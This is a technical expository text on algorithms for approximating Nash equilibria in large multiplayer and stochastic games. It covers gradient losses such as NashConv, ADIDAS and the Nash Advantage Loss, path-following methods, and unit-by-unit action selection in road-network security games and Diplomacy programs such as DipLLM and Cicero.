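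DORA also plays the seven-player game, where it samples joint actions instead of summing over all of them. The convergence proof doesn't extend to that game. DORA did well there among copies of itself but poorly among programs trained on human games.

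## Gradient methods: turning equilibrium into a loss to minimise

Double oracle still needs a meta-solver for its restricted game, which is hard to solve when there are many players. Gradient methods can solve it without guessing supports or filling in a table. They start from a set of mixed strategies, measure its distance from equilibrium, and shift all the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. Researchers call such a distance a *loss*, as in machine learning, and the repeated small steps *gradient descent*.

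### NashConv as a loss

NashConv is an obvious candidate, because it is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In the stage game of Share or Grab with v fixed at 4, suppose both players Share with probability p. Sharing then earns 4p on average and grabbing earns 1 + 2p. The two players' gains from deviating add up to

2p(1 − 2p) for p up to 1/2, and 2(2p − 1)(1 − p) for larger p.

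This loss is zero at the three equilibria, p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and rises to 0.25 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. Descent from p = 0.3 therefore ends at 1/2, and descent from p = 0.2 ends at 0.

NashConv is not convex in this game. Every point between two minima of a convex loss is also a minimum, but the strategies between this game's equilibria are not equilibria. In other games, descent may stop at a local minimum where NashConv is above zero. NashConv also has kinks, such as the one at p = 1/2, where the best response switches from Grab to Share and the slope jumps from −2 to 2.

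The gradient for one player has two parts. The first favours actions that pay the player well. The second counts against actions that make it more attractive for other players to deviate. Suppose both players Share with probability 0.6:

- Sharing earns a player 2.4 and grabbing earns 2.2, a difference of 0.2 in favour of sharing.
- The other player's best response is to Share for certain. Compared with the other player's current mix, this earns 0.4 more against a sharer and 0.4 less against a grabber. Sharing therefore adds 0.8 more to the other player's temptation than grabbing does.

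The second effect is larger, so descent lowers the probability of sharing towards 1/2. Players who followed only their own payoffs would share more and move away from the mixed equilibrium, as happens with the no-regret methods that Flokas and colleagues studied. Descent on NashConv can reach mixed equilibria that such players leave, but it requires everyone's payoffs.

When a program can compute payoffs exactly, this works well on small games. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) tests it on a simplified three-player poker game with five cards. Each player faces 20 decision situations with two options each, and so has about a million deterministic strategies. Instead of listing them, the program stores the probabilities of 40 sequences of the player's own actions. In each step, it finds every player's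 best response with a linear program, adjusts the strategies in the direction that reduces the loss, and replaces the result with the nearest valid strategies.

Ganzfried also tried minimising the largest gain instead of the sum of gains. After 20,000 steps, the largest gain was 0.0236 with that loss and 0.0016 with the sum. The largest gain depends on one player at a time, so its gradient changes abruptly whenever a different player has the most to gain.

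Fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching at each decision, did much better than descent in the early steps. The regret method later got worse and fictitious play kept oscillating, while descent improved almost steadily. Ganzfried therefore proposes running fictitious play first and then switching to descent. Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can solve this five-card game. An exact algorithm that solved the four-card version in 1.1 seconds had not solved the five-card version after eight hours.

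### Why sampling biases the loss

Larger games require sampling, which makes the maximum in NashConv a problem. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with a game where player 1 has three actions and player 2 has two. Player 2 always receives 0 and chooses A or B with equal probability. Player 1's payoffs are below, with action names added here.

| Player 1's action | Against A | Against B | Average |
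|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Right | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Safe is the best response to player 2's strategy. But a program that draws one action for player 2 and finds the best response to that action never gets Safe, because it gets Left when it draws A and Right when it draws B.

The estimated loss is also wrong. If player 1 plays Safe, the strategies are an equilibrium and nobody can gain by switching. But player 1's estimated gain from a single draw is always 1, so averaging a million such estimates still gives 1. Using more draws within each estimate reduces the error. With 10 draws, Left or Right looks better than Safe about 34% of the time, and with 100 draws, less than once in 1,000.

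A softer best response also reduces the bias. Suppose player 1 gives each action a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is a *temperature*. At τ = 1, player 1 plays Safe 45% of the time in response to player 2's true strategy, but only 26% of the time on average in response to single draws from it. At τ = 10, both figures are about 34%, so the bias has almost vanished. (Gemp and colleagues print 0.42 for the sampled response at τ = 10, but their formula gives 0.34.) However, at that temperature player 1 is choosing almost at random.

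### ADIDAS: cooling along the logit path

The soft response is an exact best response in a modified game, where each player also receives a bonus of τ times the *entropy* of their mixed strategy. Entropy is −Σ x(a) · ln x(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. A Nash equilibrium of the modified game is called a *logit equilibrium*.

At a very high temperature, only the bonus matters, so the logit equilibrium is uniform play. McKelvey and Palfrey proved in 1995 that in almost all games, a unique path of logit equilibria leads from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. For example, if mutual sharing in the stage game were worth 4.5 instead of 4, the probability of sharing along this path would be 0.5 at infinite temperature, 0.65 at τ = 1, 0.94 at τ = 0.5 and 0.997 at τ = 0.25. The original game, with 4, is an exception because uniform play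 is a logit equilibrium at every temperature and the path splits at τ = 0.5.

Gemp and colleagues combine this path with sampling in an algorithm called ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling):

1. Every player starts with equal probabilities for all actions. The temperature starts at 100.
2. The program draws one action for each player from the current strategies.
3. For each pair of players, it looks up both players' payoffs for every combination of their two actions, while the others keep the actions just drawn.
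4. It uses these pairwise tables to estimate the expected payoff of each action, and blends the estimates into a running average over earlier steps.
5. It computes soft best responses from the running averages and moves all strategies a small step down the gradient of NashConv, with the entropy bonuses included.
6. If the estimated loss is below a threshold, it halves the temperature. It then returns to step 2.

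The running average reduces the bias further because strategies change slowly, so recent draws are still informative. Starting at a high temperature also helps, since soft responses are less biased.

With n players and m actions each, a step needs fewer than (nm)² payoffs, so T steps need fewer than T(nm)², while the full table contains n·mⁿ. For seven players with 21 actions each, the bound is 21,609 payoffs per step, and the table contains 12.6 billion. The program could take more than 580,000 steps before looking up that many payoffs. Regret matching needs only 147 payoffs per step because it ignores how each player's actions affect the others' incentives. With 888 actions per player, an ADIDAS step would need about 39 million payoffs, and with 10²⁰ it would be impossible.

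ADIDAS produced the three-minute run on four-player Blotto that beat Gambit's logit solver. Regret matching also did well on that game, but it stalled or diverged on a three-action variant of a game by Shapley and on a six-player test game, while ADIDAS kept improving on both. The published curves for these games average ten runs with the best of many settings, so they leave out the time spent finding those settings.

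The largest test was a game in which each player chooses one of 21 Diplomacy programs. Gemp and colleagues calculate that estimating the win rates to within 0.015 would take about 150 games per line-up, or more than 100 million games. ADIDAS brought its estimate of NashConv below 0.03 within 100 steps, using less than 2.5% of those games. ADIDAS computed that estimate from its own running averages, not from a separate check.

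Sampling saved nothing when the players could choose among only five of the programs. The payoff table then has 330 line-ups and takes about 73,000 games to fill. ADIDAS took almost 7,000 steps of 50 draws each, which Gemp and colleagues put at about five times the number needed to fill the table.

The convergence proof for ADIDAS covers only a simpler version with exact gradients. It also assumes that the path never splits, that the temperature never has to rise along it, and that each cut in temperature is small enough. Turocy has shown that even in typical games, staying on the path may require raising the temperature for a while, but ADIDAS only lowers it. The full algorithm's gradients are also biased, so it is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In the five-program game, a variant without entropy bonuses got stuck at strategies whose loss was above zero.

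### A loss without a maximum

In 2023, Gemp and colleagues removed the source of the bias by removing the maximum. If an equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, all of a player's actions must earn the same. A program can therefore measure how unequal they are. Let gₖ be the list of expected payoffs for player k's actions, and subtract the average of the list from each entry. The loss is the sum of the squares of the results, added over all players:

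L(x) = Σ ‖gₖ − average of gₖ‖².

Subtracting the average gives the *projected gradient*, the part of the payoff gradient that a player can follow while the probabilities still add up to 1.

This loss also bounds how much players can gain by deviating. A player's gain from switching to a best response is the sum, over actions, of each action's payoff times its change in probability. These changes sum to zero, so subtracting the average payoff from every action's payoff doesn't change the gain. Two probability distributions are at most √2 apart, so the gain is at most √2 times the length of the player's projected gradient. NashConv, the sum of these gains over n players, is therefore at most √(2n · L).

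Squaring a single random estimate of a projected gradient gives, on average, a result larger than the square of the average estimate, by the variance of the estimate. The program therefore estimates each projected gradient twice, from independent draws, and multiplies the two results. Because the two estimates are independent and have the same distribution, the average of their product is exactly the square of the average estimate.

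In the game with Safe, Left and Right, the true average payoffs are 0, −0.5 and −0.5, so player 1's part of the loss is 1/6. A single draw of player 2's action gives Safe a payoff of 0 and gives Left and Right payoffs of 1 and −2 in some order. The squared norm of the projected gradient from one draw is always about 4.67. With two independent draws, the inner product of the two projected gradients is about 4.67 if the draws agree and −4.33 if they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the average is exactly 1/6.

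This loss is 1/6 even though Safe is an equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium gives Left and Right no probability, so their payoffs don't have to equal Safe's. Gemp and colleagues solve this by adding the entropy bonus again, because every logit equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. At a temperature of 0.1, player 1 plays Safe 98.7% of the time in the logit equilibrium, and the loss with the bonus is zero there. The bonus is computed from each player's exact probabilities, so it adds no sampling noise.

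The bonus does move the equilibrium slightly, which weakens the guarantee. If L now includes the bonus, NashConv in the original game is at most

τ · ln(m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ) + √(2n · L).

With seven players and 21 actions each, the first term is 21.3τ, so bringing it down to 0.05 takes a temperature of about 0.0023.

One estimate of the loss can use very few payoffs. In the game with seven players and 21 actions:

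| How the program estimates the projected gradients | Payoffs per estimate of the loss | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages | n·mⁿ | 12.6 billion |
| Draw the opponents' actions, try all of the player's own | 2nm | 294 |
| Draw everyone's actions | 2n | 14 |

In the last row, a single action represents all 21, so the program multiplies its payoff by 21. The range of possible estimates is then 441 times wider than in the middle row.

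Gemp and colleagues ran plain gradient descent on this loss in the small games and Blotto variants used to test ADIDAS. It was competitive with the other sampling methods and beat them on some games. On Blotto, it reached a low but non-zero loss because it slowed down near *saddle points*, where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. In small games built from random policies for well-known larger games, flat points far from equilibrium were usually saddle points rather than local minima, so descent could in principle escape them.

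They also prove that a different algorithm, which searches an ever finer grid over all joint strategies, reaches an approximate equilibrium from any start if the logit equilibria are isolated from each other in a certain sense. With n players and m actions each, the error bound shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(nm + 4), where T is the number of evaluations. With seven players and 21 actions, halving the bound takes about 10⁴⁵ times as many evaluations. The experiment used a seven-player game with two actions, where a symmetric strategy is a single number.

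The idea has a precedent in games without probability constraints. *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (2020) gives an unbiased estimator for methods that minimise the squared length of the players' gradients.

### Less noise from a surrogate loss

In the small example, the two-draw estimate jumps between 4.67 and −4.33, while the true value is 0.17. *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the *Nash Advantage Loss*. Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)*, from the same group, explains the main idea. Gradient descent needs an unbiased estimate of the gradient, not of the loss, so it does not need to multiply two noisy estimates.

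Let Fᵢ be the list of player i's payoffs for each action, including the effect of the entropy bonus, with the sign reversed. Zhuang and colleagues give the new loss as

Σ ⟨stop[Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ, x̂ᵢ⟩], xᵢ⟩,

where the sum runs over players, ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and x̂ᵢ is any reference strategy. The program treats everything inside "stop" as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient for player i is then just Fᵢ minus a constant, which is linear in the payoffs, so one draw gives an unbiased estimate.

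Meng and colleagues report that the variance of the estimated loss fell by several orders of magnitude and that their algorithm converged significantly faster than others.

If the reference strategy is the player's own current strategy, the loss is always zero, so its value does not measure the distance from equilibrium. Descending its gradient moves each player toward a higher payoff plus entropy bonus and ignores the other players' incentives. In the stage game of Share or Grab, when both players share with probability 0.6, this raises the probability of sharing at any temperature below about 0.49, whereas descent on NashConv without a bonus lowers it. At low temperatures, the mixed equilibrium no longer attracts nearby strategies.

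Zhuang and colleagues tested the Nash Advantage Loss on their road-network security games. In games with up to 20,029 routes for the attacker, it came much closer to equilibrium than PSRO did with the same number of samples. They also observed that an action that works early on can quickly gain probability, after which the program rarely samples the alternatives. To counter this, they draw an action, exclude it, and draw a second one from the rest to use for learning. They extend the method to games with too many routes to list by building each action in steps.

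### What a stochastic game adds

All these losses assume fixed payoffs, but in a stochastic game the continuation values move with the policies. If P is the table of transition probabilities between states under the current policies, and r is the list of a player's expected immediate payoffs, the player's values are

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Both P and r depend on everyone's policies, so a player's value is no longer linear in the player's own probabilities. The bound on NashConv above relied on that linearity. In Share or Grab, against an opponent who always Shares, a player who Shares with probability p has a value of (3 − p)/(1 − 0.5p). This is 3 at p = 0 and 4 at p = 1, but about 3.33 at p = 1/2, where a linear function would give 3.5.

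Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that as a player changes its policy at only one state, its value changes monotonically, with a slope within known bounds. Changes at several states at once can have more complicated effects.

One option is to hold the continuation values fixed, minimise a loss at each state, update the values and repeat. This replaces the exact solver inside Nash value iteration with an approximate one. *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?* (2021) studies training a neural network to predict equilibria of one-shot games, partly because Nash-Q has to solve such a game at every update. The network's prediction can also serve as a starting point for a conventional solver. A faster solver doesn't stop Nash value iteration from cycling in the keep-or-send game, because the iteration cycles there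 even with exact stage-game equilibria.

### When independent policy gradients converge

The other option is to adjust complete policies. In *policy gradient* methods, each player changes the probability of each action at each state in proportion to its effect on the player's own total payoff. For action a at state s, that effect is

d(s) · Qᵢ(s, a),

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s and Qᵢ(s, a) is averaged over the other players' actions. Players don't need to know the rules to estimate it. In the REINFORCE method, they play a whole game and then make the actions they took more likely if the total payoff was high.

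Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, analyse this kind of learning in general stochastic games. They start from the known result that a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player can improve by making a small change to their own policy. This is surprising because a non-concave value function could have local maxima where only a large change would help.

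The result requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. Suppose a player can stop now and receive 1, or go on to a second state where one action gives 3 and the other gives 0. A player who currently stops, and who would choose the 0 in the second state, gains nothing by changing either choice alone. If play sometimes starts in the second state, the player learns to take the 3 there, and going on then becomes better than stopping. The guarantee weakens as such starts become rarer.

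Finding a point where no player wants to take a small step is a separate matter from reaching it. Researchers have proved convergence from any start only for special classes:

- Two-player zero-sum games, for several variants of the method.
- *Markov potential games*, in which a single function rises whenever any player improves their own value. The players then climb the same hill, even though each looks only at their own payoff.

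*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the second class to players whose goals need not be a sum of rewards, and derives how many steps and samples a policy gradient method needs. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford use a related argument for turn-based games in which each player controls one state and receives rewards only in that state, all of the same sign. Such games always have a deterministic equilibrium, and letting players improve their policies in turn finds an approximate one in polynomial time.

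For other games, Giannou and colleagues prove convergence only from starting points near an equilibrium. They define a stability condition under which an equilibrium attracts nearby policies with high probability. Under a slightly stronger condition, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N games, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many games. If the equilibrium is deterministic, a slightly modified version of the method typically reaches it exactly after a finite number of games, despite the noise.

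In Share or Grab, the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. If both players Share with probability p, Share is better than Grab only when p is above (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.781. Players who follow their exact gradients learn to always Share if they start above that threshold and to always Grab if they start below it. If they start at 0.5, they reach the equilibrium worth 1 instead of the one worth 4. The threshold is also the mixed equilibrium, and players who start on either side of it move away from it.

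The stability condition excludes every equilibrium in which a player randomises. It requires that, close to the equilibrium, the gradients always point back towards it. But a player who randomises is indifferent between the actions in use, so shifting a little probability from one to another leaves that player's payoff unchanged, and the gradient does not point back. Flokas and colleagues found the same limitation for no-regret learning in one-shot games. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the keep-or-send game, whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed.

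### Following the path exactly

Economists who compute Markov perfect equilibria of small models can avoid this problem by tracing a path precisely. A *homotopy*, or path-following, method adds one parameter, such as the temperature, to the equations that define an equilibrium. It starts where the solution is obvious and follows that solution until the extra parameter has no effect. In a stochastic game, the unknowns are all the action probabilities and all the state values, so the continuation values adjust along the path.

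Share or Grab is small enough to trace by hand. Suppose the entropy bonus affects each choice but does not count towards the value v. The logit condition then becomes

0.5pv − 1 = τ · ln(p/(1 − p)), with v = (1 + p)/(1 − 0.5p²).

The path starts at p = 0.5 with an infinite temperature and runs as follows:

| Probability of sharing | Temperature | Value v to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
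| 0.3 | 0.94 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

It ends at the equilibrium where both always Grab. The other two equilibria lie on a separate curve. Along that curve, starting from always Share, the temperature rises to about 0.234 and then falls on the way to the mixed equilibrium. A method that changes the temperature in only one direction would lose the curve at that turning point.

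Path-following programs handle turns by tracking distance along the curve instead of temperature. The standard *predictor-corrector* method takes a short step in the direction of the curve, then solves the equations near the new point to return to the curve.

Numerical accuracy can still be a problem near the end of the path. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) reports that Gambit 16.2.1's logit tool had difficulty reaching the desired accuracy on two small games with hidden information, and proposes a different path for such games. In 2022, Cao, Dang and Xiao developed a smooth path for stationary equilibria of stochastic games in which the players are unsure of the game's data. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) cites that work and follows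 a path over sequences of actions, like those in Ganzfried's poker program. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) also works over sequences, but follows a variant of the logit path.

These methods need exact expected payoffs at every point. For two players with 10 actions each and 100 states, the system has 2,200 unknowns and 20,000 payoffs, which is manageable. With seven players, the system has only 7,700 unknowns, but each evaluation has to sum over 7 billion payoffs unless the game has structure to exploit.

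## Building a combinatorial action one piece at a time

Gradient methods and path-following methods store one probability for every action of every player. With 10²⁰ actions, a single player's mixed strategy would need 400 million terabytes at four bytes per probability. Sampling does not help, because a program needs the strategy before it can draw actions from it. Double oracle and regret matching on candidate actions avoid the storage problem by keeping a short list of actions, but they give every action missing from the list probability zero.

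A program can instead choose a combinatorial action in pieces. In Diplomacy, it picks an order for the first unit, then an order for the second unit given the first order, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, every strategy over whole actions has an exact equivalent of this form:

P(a₁, …, aₖ) = P(a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁) · … · P(aₖ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁).

If a player has 17 units with 26 possible orders each, and the program chooses orders one unit at a time, it computes 17 × 26 = 442 probabilities to draw one action. Drawing the whole action at once would mean choosing among 26¹⁷, or about 10²⁴, options.

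The chain rule alone saves no storage. The second unit needs separate probabilities for each of the first unit's 26 orders, the third unit needs them for each of the 676 pairs of earlier orders, and the full set of tables has as many free entries as the original list. Replacing the tables with a neural network does save storage, because the network takes the position and the orders chosen so far and computes the next 26 probabilities when they are needed. A network of fixed size can represent only some strategies, so this works well only if similar situations require similar probabilities.

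The program can also compute the exact probability of any given action in 17 steps. This suits methods such as the Nash Advantage Loss, which need only the payoffs of sampled actions and, for the entropy bonus, the log probabilities of those actions.

### Why each order must depend on the earlier ones

A simpler design would give each unit its own fixed probabilities, whatever the other units do. That takes only 442 numbers in total, but it rules out strategies that coordinate the units.

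Suppose an attacker has two units, and each moves north or south. A defender guards one side. The attack succeeds only if both units choose the same side and the defender guards the other. If the first unit picks a side by flipping a coin and the second unit follows the first, the attack succeeds half the time, whichever side the defender guards.

Now let the units choose independently, going north with probabilities p and q. The attack succeeds with probability pq if the defender guards the south and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the defender guards the north. The product of these two numbers is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Independent choices therefore halve the success rate the attacker can guarantee. If the units agreed to go north every time, the defender would always guard the north.

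*A Cordial Sync* (2020) gives a similar example, in which two agents play rock-paper-scissors as a team against an adversary who sees their joint strategy. Their best strategy is to pick one of the three moves at random and both play it, which they cannot do if they choose independently.

Predictability does no harm when there is no opponent to exploit it. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies games in which teammates succeed by choosing different actions. The best independent policies always use one fixed assignment of actions to teammates, while sequential policies can mix over many.

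A program can choose the orders for one player's units one at a time, because it controls all of them. In a Nash equilibrium, separate players have to choose independently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that even teammates can then do arbitrarily badly if there are several best joint actions and each teammate picks their part of any one of them. For example, if two players win 10 each by choosing the same side and lose 1,000 each by choosing different sides, they each lose 495 on average when they pick sides at random.

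### Routes through a road network

Zhuang and colleagues apply the chain rule to their road-network security games, which are one-shot and zero-sum. The attacker commits to a whole route without seeing the guards, so there are no later states and no continuation values.

Their method, Tree-based Stochastic Optimization (TSO), represents each action as a path through a tree:

- The attacker first chooses a starting junction. Each later choice is a neighbouring junction that the route has not yet visited and from which it can still reach a target.
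- The defending team chooses a road for its first defender, then a road for the second given the first, and so on.

At each step, a neural network takes the choices so far and computes probabilities for the next one, so the program never builds either tree. A mask gives impossible steps probability zero. The attacker's network needs only as many outputs as the best-connected junction has neighbours, however many routes there are.

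TSO then trains these networks with the Nash Advantage Loss. Let gₖ be the factor by which that loss multiplies the probability of action k, which the program treats as a constant. TSO keeps the same loss but writes each action's probability as the product of the probabilities along its path. Zhuang and colleagues prove that this leaves the points with zero gradient unchanged:

1. The gradient for one branch of the tree is a sum over all actions whose paths use that branch. Each term is gₖ times the probabilities of the other branches on that action's path.
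2. If every gₖ is zero, all these sums are zero.
3. Conversely, the last branch of each path belongs to only one action. The gradient there is gₖ times the probability of reaching that branch. If the gradient is zero and the probability is positive, gₖ must be zero.

The proof assumes that training can adjust every branch separately. A neural network uses the same weights for many branches, so an update that helps one can hurt another, and training can stall at strategies that are not equilibria. The result also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

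### Keeping one action from taking over

An action that looks good early on can take nearly all the probability, and the program is then slow to correct a mistake. If a *softmax* function turns the network's outputs into probabilities, a small change in an action's output changes its probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so even a very bad result hardly changes the strategy.

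*Sample-and-prune* counters this by drawing an action, excluding it, and learning from a second draw. A high-probability action is usually the one excluded, so most updates go to other actions.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that this does not affect convergence, because the original loss works with any sampling rule. However, the exclusion changes the average update. An action with probability x is available for the second draw only a fraction 1 − x of the time, and the program's reweighting does not correct for this, so the action's average update is multiplied by 1 − x. The points where all updates are zero stay the same as long as no action has probability 1, but the gradient estimate is no longer unbiased.

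In a test with 22,500 defender placements, training without sample-and-prune got stuck at a clearly worse strategy.

### How TSO performs

Zhuang and colleagues tested games of three sizes:

| Game | Junctions | Roads | Attacker's routes | Defenders' placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 | 40 | 92 | 121 |
| Medium, one defender | 64 | 300 | 1,955, 6,468 or 20,029 | 150 |
| Medium, two defenders | 64 | 300 | 513 | 22,500 |
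| Large | 10,000 | 31,660 | Too many to list | 31,660 |

(Their main text gives 50 placements for the medium games with one defender, but their table gives 150.)

NashConv can be computed exactly in the small and medium games. TSO ended about as close to equilibrium as the Nash Advantage Loss with a full list of actions, and much closer than PSRO. In the medium games, TSO converged faster than the Nash Advantage Loss. Even the game with 20,029 routes has only about 3 million payoffs, and linear programming can solve a zero-sum game of that size exactly, so these tests check TSO's accuracy but don't show that it is needed.

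The results also depend on tuning. Across 27 combinations of settings on the smallest graph, the final NashConv ranged from 0.028 to 0.302. With good settings, NashConv stayed between 0.031 and 0.039 in medium games as the number of defenders rose from two to five. Each defender had ten possible roads, so five defenders had 100,000 joint placements.

The Nash Advantage Loss needs a list of routes, so it could not run in the large game. Training took four days with TSO and about two weeks with PSRO. Zhuang and colleagues could not compute NashConv for this game, so they had the trained strategies play each other, along with attackers and defenders that choose at random.

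TSO's defender was clearly the best. Attackers won between 68% and 75% of games against it and at least 98.9% against every other defender. The evidence for TSO's attacker is weaker. It won 75.0% of games against TSO's defender, while the two random attackers won 72.6% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so a gap this small could easily be chance.

These win rates also don't measure how close the strategies are to equilibrium. An attacker trained specifically against TSO's defender might find routes that the defender rarely guards.

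### Diplomacy orders from a language model

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) apply the chain rule to no-press Diplomacy, a game with seven players and many turns. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to play it. For each unit, the model picks from a list of candidate orders, given a description of the board and the orders it has already chosen that turn.

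The training target comes from a search that looks for high-scoring actions while staying close to a model of human play. Let Q(a) be the search's estimate of the score of a complete action a, and let τ(a) be the action's probability in the human model. The target policy makes the probability of each action proportional to the weight

W(a) = τ(a)^β · exp(Q(a)),

where β sets how strongly the human model counts. To turn this into choices for single units, Xu and colleagues score an order by the logarithm of the total weight of all complete actions that contain it and the orders already given. For example, two units might have these weights:

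| | Second unit supports | Second unit holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit attacks | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| First unit holds | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The weights add up to 20, so the target probability of an attack with support is 8/20. If the units choose in sequence, the first attacks with probability 9/20 and the second then supports it with probability 8/9, which also gives 8/20. Xu and colleagues prove that the totals cancel in this way for any number of units, so the sequential policy is equivalent to the original.

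The totals are hard to compute because, for the first of 17 units, each has 26¹⁶, or about 4 × 10²², terms. Xu and colleagues replace each total with the weight of a single complete action found by the search. This lower bound is accurate only if that action outweighs all the other ways of completing the order. In the example, the totals favour holding with the first unit, 11 to 9, but the largest single weights favour attacking, 8 to 6. The equivalence theorem therefore covers the ideal target, but the model trains on an approximation of it.

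Their second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games. If both players repeatedly update their policies towards this target, their average policies approach an approximate equilibrium with an error of at most βδ, where δ is the largest value of ln(1/τ(a)) over a player's actions. (If the players differ, the larger of the two products applies.)

This bound is weak when there are many actions. With 26¹⁷ actions, the human model must give at least one of them a probability of 1/26¹⁷ or less, so δ is at least 55. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their search, which makes the bound at least 5.5, while scores range only from 0 to 1. Even if we count only the 50 candidate actions the search considers, the bound is at least 0.39.

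The theorem also does not apply to seven-player Diplomacy, and DipLLM does not update its policy repeatedly against an opponent. Xu and colleagues trained DipLLM on positions from games played by DipNet, the program that imitates humans. They cite earlier work suggesting that methods with zero-sum guarantees also do well with more than two players, but the evidence is empirical.

### DipLLM against Cicero

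Cicero, a Diplomacy program from Meta with 2.7 billion parameters, was the strongest opponent. Xu and colleagues ran games in which one program played against six copies of another, with both drawn at random from a group of five. None of the programs searched during play. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so equally strong programs average 14.3%.

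| Program | Average score | Games won | Games in which it was eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 29.4% |
| DNVI (like DORA, but started from human games) | 6.6% | 4.3% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 68.8% |

The standard errors are at most 0.3 percentage points for the scores, so DipLLM's lead over Cicero is small but unlikely to be chance.

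The results of direct matches are less consistent. According to the main text, DipLLM won more than 14.3% of its games against six copies of Cicero, even when Cicero used search. An appendix table gives 13.1% for DipLLM without search. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that DipLLM was weaker, because equally strong programs win 14.3% each only if every game has a winner. In the same table, DipLLM's average score was 16.7%, slightly above an equal share, and a short search during play raised it to 20.2%.

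Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM used 1.5% of Cicero's training data, a figure they estimated from GPU use because the Cicero paper gives no exact number. The comparison also favours DipLLM because DipLLM relies on an existing language model, human-imitating program and value network.

They also tested how much the unit-by-unit choices contributed, with each version playing alone against six copies of DipNet:

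| How the language model chooses orders | Score without fine-tuning | Score with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All units in one step | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| One unit at a time | 9.9% | 29.4% |

Choosing one unit at a time makes by far the larger difference. But a language model that writes a complete set of orders also produces the action in sequence, word by word, so part of the gain may come from the candidate orders that DipLLM receives for each unit. These prevent illegal orders and reduce the choice to a few options.

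### When short strategies are provably enough

A neural network may not be able to represent any equilibrium of a game. In *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some equilibrium has a short description in games where chance removes some of each player's actions every time they play. For example, bad weather may keep a patrol ship out of part of its area. Players see which of their own actions are available but not which of their opponents' are.

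When the available actions vary, a strategy needs a separate distribution for each possible set of them. With 66 actions, there are up to 2⁶⁶ − 1, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, such sets. Schwarz and colleagues prove that one weight per action is enough to approximate any strategy as closely as desired, provided that one player's available actions are independent of the others'. The player chooses among the available actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. This works because, with independence, payoffs depend only on how often a player takes each action overall, and weights can match any achievable frequencies arbitrarily closely.

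Suppose that in matching pennies, the player who wins when the coins match has tails available only 80% of the time. That player needs to show tails half the time overall, and so 62.5% of the time when it is available. Weights of 0.625 for tails and 0.375 for heads achieve this exactly.

If tails is available only 40% of the time, the player should show it whenever possible. Weights can only approximate this strategy, because heads needs a positive weight for the rounds in which tails is missing.

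The independence assumption matters. Without it, Schwarz and colleagues construct two-player zero-sum games in which no short description of an approximate equilibrium exists.

They also give a learning algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. It compares a player's results with those of the best fixed ranking of actions, where the player always takes the highest-ranked action available. Another procedure turns the average play into weights. Within six minutes, the algorithm found approximate equilibria of random games with 350 actions per player, while a linear program that listed all the action sets could handle only 11. The linear program solves the game exactly, so the two are compared only on running time.

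*Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with several moves, such as backgammon, where dice determine the available moves. The weights then take up about as much space as a strategy for the same game with all actions available. This requires that availability be independent across all decisions and that players learn which actions they have only when they reach a decision.

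Both results still need one weight per action, so they don't shorten a strategy over 10²⁰ actions.

### Finding the best action is still hard

Choosing an action one piece at a time makes it easy to draw an action and compute its probability, but not to find the best one. In the table of weights above, a program that picks the most likely order for each unit in turn has the first unit hold, because the actions in which it holds have a total weight of 11, compared with 9 for those in which it attacks. The second unit then supports it, which gives an action with a weight of 6. The best action, an attack with support, has a weight of 8.

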